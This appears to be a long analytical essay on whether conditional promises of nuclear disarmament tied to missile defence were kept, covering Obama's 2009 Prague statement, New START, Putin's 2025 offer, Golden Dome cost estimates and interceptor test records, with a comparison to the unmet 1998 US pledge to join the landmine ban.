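Bush had planned a radar in the Czech Republic and interceptors in Poland to defend against missiles from Iran. Russia objected that bases so near its borders would weaken its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, according to The Moscow Times' *US Shelves Missile Defense Plans*. In Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama said that the United States would go ahead "as long as the threat from Iran persists". If that threat disappeared, so would "the driving force for missile defense construction in Europe". The Arms Control Association's text adds "at this time", which other versions leave out.

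Strictly speaking, Obama was predicting a change in motives. He did not say that construction would stop, or who would decide that the threat had gone. But Russian officials took his statement as a promise, and they had some reason to. A month earlier, Obama had described to reporters a letter he had sent to President Dmitry Medvedev, and had told them that weakening Iran's commitment to nuclear weapons would reduce the need for a missile defence.

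In September 2009 Obama replaced the Polish and Czech plan with what the White House's *President Obama Speaks on Missile Defense in Europe* (2009) calls a "phased, adaptive approach". The new system would intercept shorter-range Iranian missiles, according to PBS's *U.S. Scraps Bush Approach on Missile Shield in Eastern Europe* (2009). This made the condition harder to meet, because Iran already had large numbers of these missiles. Bush's system was mainly for long-range missiles that Iran had yet to build, so a halt to Iran's programme might have removed the need for it. Obama's plan later included interceptor bases at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland.

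On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to accept inspections and limit its uranium enrichment for ten to fifteen years in return for relief from sanctions. The same day Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, reminded the Americans of what Obama had said in Prague. Putin later argued that the Americans had misled Russia about the purpose of their missile defences in Europe, because construction was continuing even though the Iranian nuclear threat had gone. American officials replied that the deal did not cover missiles, and that Iran was still developing them.

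The wording of the speech favours the Americans, because Obama had defined the threat as "Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile activity" and Iran tested a new medium-range missile three months after signing the deal. The Russians had the stronger argument on substance. A missile with a conventional warhead can wreck a building, but governments do not usually build continental defences against that level of damage. Still, the deal's nuclear limits were temporary and bases take years to build, which gave the American case some substance too.

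The United States opened the Romanian base in May 2016 and began construction in Poland the next day. The Polish base opened in November 2024. By then the original condition was further than ever from being met, because President Donald Trump had taken the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018 and Iran had resumed enriching uranium well beyond the deal's limits.

Obama's statement *lapsed*, to the extent that it was a promise at all. One can call it broken only by reading "threat" as the nuclear programme alone. Even on that reading, it would have been awkward to honour. Obama had made the statement partly for Russia's benefit, and stopping work on the bases would have pleased the Russian government. But Poland and Romania feared Russia and valued the bases as a sign of American commitment, especially after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

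In 2013 the United States cancelled the last phase of the plan, a faster interceptor for use against intercontinental missiles, which Russia had objected to most. The United States cited money and the North Korean threat and asked for nothing in return, and Russia offered no further arms cuts.

### New START puts the link in its preamble

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, provided for inspections, and took effect in February 2011. Russia wanted the treaty to restrict missile defences, and the US Senate would not have approved one that did.

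New START's preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive arms and noted that it would matter more as offensive arms were reduced. It also said that existing defences did not undermine either side's forces, so either side could still argue that future ones did. The only restriction on defences in the body of the treaty barred both countries from converting launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for interceptors, or the reverse, which the United States had no plans to do.

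Russia then issued a statement saying that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quantity or quality, and that a build-up threatening Russia's nuclear forces would be grounds for leaving. The United States replied in its own statement that its defences were not aimed at Russia and that it intended to keep improving them. The Senate made the same point when it approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

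The 2010 exchange of statements resembled the one over START I in 1991, but Russia's condition had become vaguer. The ABM Treaty had ended, so the condition could no longer be withdrawal from it, and Russia alone would judge when American defences had become threatening.

The United States built up its defences, raising its interceptor force from 30 to 44 and opening the European sites. In November 2011 Medvedev warned that Russia might leave New START over the European plans. Russia stayed in the treaty, and both countries met its limits by the February 2018 deadline. In 2021 they extended it for five years.

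In March 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo able to cross an ocean, neither of which fell under New START's limits. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes American missile defence as grounds for "compensatory measures outside the scope" of New START. Russia's compliance with New START is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because a government can keep to a limit on one class of weapon for years if it is free to build another.

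In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended New START. Putin accused NATO of seeking to attack Russian nuclear facilities, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Honor New START Limits for a Year After Expiration* (2025). Three years later, the ministry's statement listed missile defence among the key reasons, along with the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy". Russia had long objected to missile defence, but little about it had changed in the months before the suspension. The war, however, had changed almost everything else in the relationship. It seems unlikely that Russia would have suspended the treaty over missile defence alone.

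Russia and the United States both said they would still observe the numerical limits. Inspections did not resume, and the two countries stopped exchanging data. It is therefore less certain whether they kept to the limits in the last three years, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

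Russia *kept* its promise to limit its forces, as far as anyone could tell, until the treaty expired, but it *broke* its promise to allow inspections. Russia maintains that American breaches justified the suspension, but the treaty provided only for withdrawal on three months' notice. Russia did not withdraw, so it never carried out its threat to leave if American defences grew. The similar threats of 1972 and 1991 were not carried out either.

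### Golden Dome and Putin's one-year offer

For two decades, American officials had told Russia and China that US homeland missile defence was meant to stop small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Trump's order for Golden Dome abandoned that assurance by calling for a defence against missiles from major powers too, with some interceptors in space. The programme is priced at $175 billion and would include a new missile field in the Midwest, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026).

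New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and the parties had already used its one permitted extension. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year. The transcript in the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025) records two conditions, that the United States act "in a similar spirit" and that it avoid steps that would upset the existing balance of deterrence. Putin told his officials to watch American missile defence closely, "including preparations for the deployment of interceptors in outer space", and warned that carrying out such plans could "nullify" Russia's efforts.

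Putin's offer was conditional on the United States building no missile defences, or at least no new ones. Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, points out that Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or even an American announcement. The United States only had to avoid upsetting the balance. That made the offer easy to accept but also easy to abandon, because Russia would decide for itself what upset the balance. Golden Dome could already have counted as "preparations" on the day Putin spoke.

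Washington's first reaction was friendly. Trump's press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good", as Liang reports, but no formal reply followed. In January 2026 Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires". Hours after it expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" one, according to DW (2026). Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that some American politicians argued against Putin's offer because keeping the old limits would hinder a response to China's nuclear build-up. The offer was *never agreed*. Missile defence figured in Russia's conditions, but China seems to have weighed more in the American refusal.

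Russia then partly carried out its offer to keep to New START's limits anyway. On the eve of the treaty's expiry, its foreign ministry had announced that neither country was bound any longer. A week later, Lavrov told the Duma that Putin's moratorium "will remain as long as the U.S. doesn't exceed these limits", according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. AFP (2026) described this as backtracking from the ministry's position. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which neither government confirmed.

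Lavrov's condition is also narrower than Putin's because it concerns only the number of American weapons. The table shows how Moscow's stated conditions have changed since 1991.

| Statement | What would release Moscow from its limits | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet statement on START I, 1991 | American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a violation of it | Withdrawal, yes; violations were open to dispute |
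| Russian statement on New START, 2010 | American defences that threaten Russia's nuclear forces | No, Russia would judge |
| Putin's offer, September 2025 | The US fails to reciprocate, or upsets the balance, for example with interceptors in space | Partly; interceptors in orbit would be visible |
| Lavrov's pledge, February 2026 | The US exceeds New START's limits | Launchers, yes; warheads, only roughly |

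Moscow may have dropped the missile defence condition because nothing had yet gone into orbit, or because it could not afford a larger arsenal during the war in Ukraine. Lavrov may not have meant to drop it at all, since he also told the Duma that Russia would be guided by its analysis of American military policy. His pledge is still in effect, so it is too early to judge whether Russia will keep it, and Russia gives up little by keeping it while the United States stays near the old limits.

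Another Russian moratorium suggests caution. After the treaty on medium-range missiles collapsed in 2019, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles on land unless the United States did. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, and Putin said in September that Western deployments in Europe and Asia had forced it to do so. NATO governments had never accepted that the moratorium was real, because they believed Russia already had a banned missile in service. Russia had also fired a new medium-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, nine months before the moratorium ended. Russia presents the promise as withdrawn when its condition failed, but if NATO was right, Russia had been breaking it from the start.

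### China's condition

China has never signed a treaty limiting its nuclear arsenal. Liang reports that the day after Putin's offer, a Chinese spokesman praised his "positive stance" but repeated that China would not join negotiations until the United States and Russia had made further substantial cuts. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) cites Pentagon estimates of more than 600 Chinese warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

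China has a reasonable argument about numbers, but it has not said how far others must cut before it would join. That leaves China to decide when its condition has been met, and meanwhile its arsenal is growing. The end of New START has also made the cuts it is waiting for less likely. China's position is more an invitation to others than a promise, so it cannot be judged as kept or broken.

China also has more to fear from missile defence than Russia does. A defence that could stop 100 warheads would stop about one in fifteen if Russia fired the 1,550 that New START allowed it, but one in six if China fired 600. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly accused the United States of seeking "absolute strategic security", according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. They condemned Golden Dome again at a summit in Beijing on 20 May 2026, as Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US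 on nuclear, security issues* (2026) reports. China does not seem to have followed either statement with an offer to limit its weapons if the United States limits its defences. Such an offer would at least test whether American defences are the reason for China's build-up.

Trump had visited Beijing the week before and proposed that all three countries cap their warheads. He said President Xi Jinping's response was "very positive". In September a Russian ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, warned that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered talks on a successor to New START (Fenin 2026, *Атомный разрыв*). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, meanwhile said those talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Moscow was asking for negotiations while treating Golden Dome as an obstacle to them, much as it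 had treated SDI forty years earlier.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Xi repeated his earlier call for a ban on nuclear weapons. The declaration contains no numbers and no condition about missile defence, so the dialogue is the only promise in it that could be kept or broken.

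The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes, as a simpler step, that the five long-established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. None of them has taken up the proposal. The year that Putin offered runs out on 5 February 2027, when Russia is to decide whether to keep observing the limits.

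## Tests and cost studies: did missile defence ever meet the condition?

The Soviet Union did not accept Reagan's offers, so nobody ever had to rule officially on whether a missile defence worked well enough to trigger disarmament. But physicists, congressional analysts and the Pentagon's own testers have been assessing American missile defences for forty years, and they have published enough to show whether a signed promise would have required disarmament.

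### The standard Nitze set

Nitze's tests of February 1985 came closest to an official trigger for disarmament. They required a defence to be feasible, survivable and cheaper to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes him as saying that if the new technologies fell short, "we are not about to deploy them". Scrapping missiles would presumably have required a defence to pass at least the same tests. But Nitze left the most important part of the standard undefined, because he did not say how many warheads a feasible defence had to stop.

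The cost criterion compares the price of adding a warhead with the price of stopping it. Suppose the Soviet Union could add one warhead for $30 million, including its share of the missile's cost, and the United States needed two interceptors to stop it. The defence would pass only if each interceptor cost less than $15 million. At $10 million each, for example, the United States would spend $20 million to offset $30 million of Soviet spending.

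Decoys lower that price quickly. The table assumes that a convincing decoy costs $1 million and that the defender must fire two interceptors at every object that might be a warhead.

| What the attacker adds | Attacker's cost | Interceptors needed | Defence passes if an interceptor costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 warhead | $30 million | 2 | $15 million |
| 1 warhead and 1 decoy | $31 million | 4 | $7.75 million |
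| 1 warhead and 9 decoys | $39 million | 20 | $1.95 million |

If a defence fails on cost, a rival can spend less to restore its ability to retaliate than the defender spends to take it away. The rival then has little reason to bargain its missiles away.

### Two studies of SDI

Lasers and particle beams attracted much of the early interest in SDI because a beam could in principle reach a missile thousands of kilometres away while its engines were still burning. Physicists disagreed sharply about whether such weapons could work, so the American Physical Society, their main US professional body, convened a study group from universities, industry and weapons laboratories. Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues published the results in 1987 as *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*.

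The group estimated how powerful a beam would have to be to destroy a missile and compared that with what laboratories had achieved. Every candidate fell short by at least a factor of a hundred. Chemical lasers had passed 200 kilowatts and needed to be at least a hundred times more powerful. Excimer lasers, which emit short pulses of ultraviolet light, had produced about 10 kilojoules per pulse and needed at least 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. The group left open the possibility that the weapons could work, but estimated that researchers would need "a decade or more" of intensive work before anyone could make an informed decision about them. Even in the best case, that decision would have come after the end of 1996, when Reagan's Reykjavik offer would have eliminated the last ballistic missiles.

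Supporters of SDI thought this too gloomy. In *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*, Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, disputed ten technical points with the group's chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* conceded that the physics was basically good "as far as it goes", but argued that the group had underrated how fast research was moving. So far the group's caution has held up better. Golden Dome's managers have put directed-energy weapons in a stage they hope to complete by 2035.

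A more damaging objection was that the group had studied the wrong weapons. Physics Today reported that the SDI office had turned, during the study, to interceptors that destroy their targets by collision. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, examined that plan the following year. It started from the SDI office's own three-phase design, consulted a panel that included both contractors and critics, and held workshops on software and possible Soviet responses.

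According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), the United States might be able to deploy the first phase of its missile defence between 1995 and 2000 if research and production went extraordinarily fast. That phase might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads on attacking Soviet intercontinental missiles, and would soon need reinforcement as the Soviets improved their forces. SDI officials wanted the first phase only to make Soviet planners less confident. They left the goal of eliminating the threat from nuclear missiles to the third phase.

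The agency also doubted that the system would survive an attack. The Soviets could probably adapt existing missiles to carry nuclear warheads up to the American satellites, though SDI officials replied that protective measures could deal with this. Software was another problem, because nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the agency had concluded the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. The foreword to the published study is milder and calls dependable software "a formidable challenge".

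Reagan had offered to share the defence, but the agency found that SDI officials and their contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had comparable defences in space. It warned that each side might then have a strong reason to strike first at the other's satellites. Sharing might therefore have made a crisis more dangerous, even though it would have kept the two sides equal.

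### Eleven hits in twenty tests

The defence the United States eventually built is much more modest. It has 44 ground-based interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, which are designed to hit warheads as they coast through space. To meet George W. Bush's 2004 deadline, the government exempted the system from the rule that weapons must pass flight tests before the Pentagon buys them. Most of the interceptors went into their silos before any interceptor of the same design had hit a target. Nitze had said that the United States would not deploy a defence until it met his standards, but Bush deployed this one before testing it.

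The interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, according to the American Physical Society. By comparison, the US Navy tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it and still fires about five a year. The interceptor tests were also easier than a real attack would be. In every successful one, the testers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky. Only two tests used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

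Defenders would compensate for a 55 percent success rate by firing several interceptors at each target. If failures are unrelated, four interceptors have a 96 percent chance of stopping a single warhead. Against ten warheads, the chance of stopping them all falls to about 66 percent, and the attempt uses 40 of the 44 interceptors. But failures may be related. If the interceptors share a design fault, or if all four home in on the same decoy, firing four works no better than firing one. Testers have fired more than one interceptor at a target only once, in 2019, when they used two.

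The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that develops these systems, has published a much better record of 92 hits in 112 attempts. This record covers all American systems that destroy their targets by collision, including Patriot, which defends against short-range missiles. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, objected to an earlier version of this total because only 17 of its 81 attempts were by the ground-based system. The overall record does show that hitting a missile with a missile is a mature technique, but that has not been the main doubt for some time.

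The most favourable official judgement comes from the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who does not work for the developer. The director concluded in 2024 that the system, with all its planned radars and control systems, has shown that it can defend the country against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". But three years earlier the same office had found the computer models too weak to support any numerical estimate of effectiveness. Those models matter a great deal because there have been only 20 flight tests.

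### What the physicists found in 2025

The American Physical Society published another report on missile defence in 2022 and revised it in 2025. Its panel asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. The panel made the defender's task easier by leaving out Russia, China and missiles with several warheads. It still concluded that the present system could not be expected to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

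The system does badly on Nitze's other two criteria. It depends on a small number of large radars, which an enemy could attack or blind. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and many radars could not track objects inside or behind it. Each interceptor costs about $70 million, and operators would fire four or five at every object they could not rule out as a warhead. Stopping one object therefore costs between $280 million and $350 million, and that object may be a metal-coated balloon. The United States is so much richer than North Korea that it might choose to pay this anyway, but it could not do so for long against Russia or China.

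The Missile Defense Agency rejected the 2022 edition's conclusions, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The agency's replacement interceptor, which will carry several kill vehicles, may eventually improve the defence. Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the interceptor was still awaiting its design review, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

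### The price of Golden Dome

Golden Dome brings back the most ambitious part of SDI, interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a 1961 Air Force programme and describes the current design as more or less the one that came out of SDI. An interceptor has only a few minutes to reach a missile before the missile's engines stop. Because satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, most are out of range at any moment, and the defender has to buy hundreds to keep one within range.

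In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system able to do what Trump's order required would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors accounting for 60 percent. CBO had no detailed plan to work from, so it designed its own system. The space layer would need 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, and nearly 1,600 replacements a year because each satellite would last about five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

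The space layer could engage up to ten intercontinental missiles at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. If the number of satellites has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles, which is roughly true when an enemy launches them together from one area, each extra missile requires another 780 satellites, at a cost of about $17 billion before any replacements. No country pays anything like that for a missile, so on these figures the space layer falls far short of Nitze's cost criterion. CBO's analysts also expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the whole system, according to WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*.

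General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and insists that outside analysts have misunderstood his plans. His figure is lower than theirs partly because it covers a smaller system over a shorter period. In September 2026 he said that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports. A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage will have to rely mostly on existing weapons, because companies will not begin flight tests of the space interceptors until 2027. The programme's first large tests mainly covered software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*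 (2026).

### Why the argument never ends

The technical dispute centres on decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon down, so it travels alongside a heavy warhead, and an attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon to make it look like the decoys. A 2012 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called telling warheads from decoys the most formidable challenge in intercepting warheads in space. More flight tests might not settle the dispute, because American testers can only guess what North Korea's decoys look like.

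Much of the relevant evidence is secret. The Defense Department would not let the Office of Technology Assessment publish the three chapters of its 1988 study that covered decoys, other countermeasures and attacks on the system itself. It has also refused to brief the budget office's analysts on Golden Dome, while complaining that they do not understand it. Some of this secrecy is justified, but it means that the people best placed to judge these systems are mostly those building them.

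The Missile Defense Agency runs its own flight tests, which cost between $200 million and $300 million each. It has said that the tests are also meant to convince other countries that their missiles will fail, which gives it a reason to choose tests it expects to pass. It developed its own models of enemy missiles, and the Pentagon's intelligence agency has not validated them. Auditors at the GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, complained in 2020 that the Missile Defense Agency had missed planned tests and so could not fully evaluate its weapons. The critics may be biased too, since Grego, who helped lead the society's recent study, has long worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI. Still, the National Academies had reached similar conclusions about the ground-based system in a review that Congress ordered.

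The standard also keeps rising, because opponents respond and American aims have expanded, so a system that met it in 2004 could fail it in 2026 without getting any worse. Russia has developed the Sarmat, a large missile that can carry many warheads and devices for getting them past defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new silos. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that the defence should be able to stop.

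### Defence against a few missiles

Supporters of missile defence can fairly say that many of these criticisms concern full-scale attacks. Trachtenberg (2025) notes in *Defending America* that the United States did not aim to defend against such attacks for many years after leaving the ABM Treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defences give leaders time and options in a crisis. Neither benefit requires a perfect defence. A government with three missiles might hesitate to threaten Los Angeles if it thought all three would probably fail, and an American president might feel less pressure to strike the missiles on the ground.

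Recent wars seem to support the case for limited defence, but against easier targets than intercontinental missiles. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest. No American test of the ground-based interceptors has attempted to reproduce such a large attack under combat conditions. However, Israel had warning, and the missiles flew at about 3 kilometres per second, compared with more than 7 for an intercontinental warhead. Many of the interceptors also worked inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys.

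The larger difference is what counts as success. Some missiles got through but did little damage, because they carried conventional explosives and mostly fell on or near air bases. At the same rate of interception, two to four out of ten nuclear missiles would get through. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* concludes that Israel's successes are not evidence that Golden Dome will work. That seems right for a nuclear attack, though Israel's successes show that an imperfect defence can be well worth having against conventional weapons. An American ship came closer to the harder task in November 2020, when it destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, though in very favourable conditions.

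Even small nuclear attacks may be too large for the present system. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists several attacks that supporters of limited defence want to be able to stop. The last column of the table assumes four interceptors for each warhead and no decoys. The North Korean figures also assume two warheads on each missile.

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Interceptors needed |
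|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch of one missile | 1 | 5 to 10 | 20 to 40 |
| North Korea's full force, perhaps soon | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Limited strike by Russia or China | 12 | 60 | 240 |
| Unauthorised launch by a Russian submarine | 16 | about 100 | about 400 |

The United States has 44 interceptors. With these, it could expect to handle an accidental launch or a handful of simple North Korean missiles carrying one warhead each, but very little else.

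No American defence has met Nitze's criteria against the Soviet or Russian missile force, and none has come close. The Pentagon's chief tester accepts that defence against a few simple North Korean missiles is feasible, but the system remains vulnerable to attack and far too expensive to expand. Defences against shorter-range conventional missiles have worked in combat, but no government had offered to give up nuclear weapons in return for those. If Reagan and Gorbachev had signed a promise to scrap their strategic missiles once a defence worked, the condition would still not have been met.

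The evidence supports Reagan's Reykjavik proposal somewhat better, because a defence would have had to stop only hidden missiles. The technology has shown some promise only against a few missiles at a time. But a single hidden Soviet missile could have carried ten warheads and good decoys, and even without the decoys, ten warheads would use up nearly all the interceptors the United States has today.

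## Comparison cases: landmines, cluster munitions and smallpox virus

Missile defence may be the hardest technology to develop that a disarmament promise has ever depended on. Other promises have depended on more modest advances, such as a munition that a soldier fires by remote control, a bomblet that reliably explodes, or a drug against smallpox. Engineers and scientists delivered several of these, and governments then had to decide whether to keep their promises.

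### The American pledge to join the landmine ban

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near. The Ottawa Convention, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, bans these mines and gives each member four years to destroy its stocks. President Clinton had called for a worldwide ban but did not sign, saying the mines were critical to the defence of South Korea. He also wanted to keep "mixed systems", which scatter antipersonnel mines among antitank mines so that soldiers on foot cannot easily clear a path for their vehicles.

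On 15 May 1998, President Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, set out a new position in a letter to Senator Patrick Leahy, a leading supporter of the ban on antipersonnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*, the United States would sign the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 "if we succeed in identifying and fielding suitable alternatives" to its antipersonnel mines and mixed systems. It would also stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, except in mixed systems.

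The letter was part of a bargain. Congress had passed a one-year moratorium on the use of antipersonnel mines, due to start in February 1999, and Leahy agreed to let the president waive it in return for the pledge. The administration avoided a firm restriction due to start in nine months by accepting a conditional one almost eight years away.

Berger called the pledge "a solemn commitment on the part of this Administration", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Shift in US Landmines Policy* (1998). That administration left office five years before the pledge fell due. In 2000, Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that 2003 was a deadline but 2006 only an "objective", and that the search for alternatives to mixed systems had no deadline. Nobody had defined "suitable", and the government would decide for itself whether an alternative qualified.

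The promise did produce some action. Near the end of his presidency, Clinton said that the United States had destroyed more than 3.3 million of its older mines and budgeted $970 million for the search (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

### What the 2001 study found

Congress paid for an independent assessment of the alternatives, which the National Research Council published as *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001). The committee asked which weapons or tactics could, by 2006, give American forces advantages similar to those of mines. It had no time for simulations, so its members used what they admitted were subjective scores to compare each candidate with existing mines on military effectiveness, humanitarian effects, technical risk, tactics and cost.

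The Ottawa Convention bans mines that are set off by their victims, but it allows munitions that do the same damage if a soldier watches the area, identifies the target and fires. The Army was developing such a system to replace the long-lasting mines it kept for Korea. The committee thought the system could be ready by 2006 if it was developed aggressively, and that it would perform at least as well as the old mines while killing fewer civilians and friendly soldiers.

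But the Army was considering a "battlefield override switch", a software setting that would let the munitions explode without an operator and so turn a legal weapon back into a banned one. The committee advised the Pentagon to write two versions of the software, one with the switch and one without, so that a president could choose later. Whether this substitute met the condition would then depend on that choice as much as on engineering.

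Mixed systems were harder to replace, and the committee expected no full equivalent by 2006 under existing policy. An antitank mine called the Hornet could do most of what they did, but soldiers had to place it by hand, whereas aircraft and artillery could scatter the mixed systems from a distance. The committee suggested toughening the Hornet to survive being dropped. It also found that, apart from one search for ideas, the Pentagon was doing little that could lead to a satisfactory replacement. Technical difficulty and a lack of funding both seem to have delayed one.

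Comparing substitutes with existing mines set a high standard, since it assumed that the Army needed everything those mines did. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American forces in Korea, thought the mines' usefulness to those forces was "minimal". One argument for mixed systems was that the antipersonnel mines would delay an attacker for twenty minutes, long enough for extra air strikes. Human Rights Watch objected that this applied only to soldiers clearing mines on foot, while most attackers would come through in armoured vehicles. The Pentagon said war games confirmed its need for mines in Korea but kept the assumptions secret, so outsiders could not check them. If the critics were right, a less capable substitute would have been enough, or the Army might have needed none.

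The committee also questioned the goal. Most American mines destroyed or deactivated themselves after a set time, and the committee considered them safe and militarily useful. It warned that some alternatives permitted by the treaty might be less humane. A government that accepted this argument could decide it had solved the humanitarian problem without joining the treaty.

### Six policies in 27 years

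President George W. Bush more or less took that view. In February 2004 his administration announced that the United States would not join the convention, would keep self-destructing mines indefinitely, and would stop using longer-lasting, or "persistent", mines after 2010. Later presidents changed the policy four more times.

| Year | President | Rule on antipersonnel mines | Joining the treaty |
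|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | No use outside Korea from 2003, except in mixed systems | By 2006, if suitable alternatives are in service |
| 2004 | Bush | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere; no persistent mines after 2010 | Rejected |
| 2014 | Obama | No production or purchase; no use outside Korea | "Ultimately", with no date |
| 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere | No commitment |
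| 2022 | Biden | Use, production and transfer banned almost everywhere except Korea | No date |
| 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere | No commitment |

Bush cancelled the 1998 pledge two years before it could fall due, so the verdict is *withdrawn*. The pledge would probably have lapsed anyway, because nothing suggests that the Pentagon was close to replacing its mixed systems. The Army later fielded Spider, a remote-controlled system that grew out of the project the committee had praised. Spider could have helped to fulfil the pledge if it had still been in force.

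In 2014, Obama revived the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty and announced a new study of alternatives to landmines, Just Security reported at the time. But he dropped the deadline, the most demanding part of Clinton's pledge. His officials said that the need to defend South Korea ruled out any change of policy there. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* disputes this, arguing that South Korean forces have taken over the mines along the border with the North. It adds that American forces have used only one antipersonnel mine since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002.

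Given that record, the reversals look odd, because presidents have fought over permission to use a weapon that the armed forces almost never use. Presumably they did so because military planners value mines for large wars that have not happened. In 2020 the White House said that Obama's restrictions could leave American forces at "a severe disadvantage", according to HSToday's *Trump Administration Loosens Obama-Era Restrictions on Land Mine Use*.

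Biden's administration weakened his ban in November and December 2024 by announcing that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine under what it called a "limited exception" (Arms Control Association, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Landmine Monitor (2025) notes that the transfer broke a 32-year American moratorium on exports.

On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, cancelled the rest of Biden's policy. Its memorandum ordered a new policy within 90 days, with no geographical limits, and let regional commanders approve the use of mines. Under the memorandum, the armed services may now destroy mines only if they are unsafe or do not work, and should also explore "landmine alternatives" that would reduce the risk to civilians. The search for alternatives that began in 1997 therefore continues, but finding them would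 no longer oblige the United States to give up any mines.

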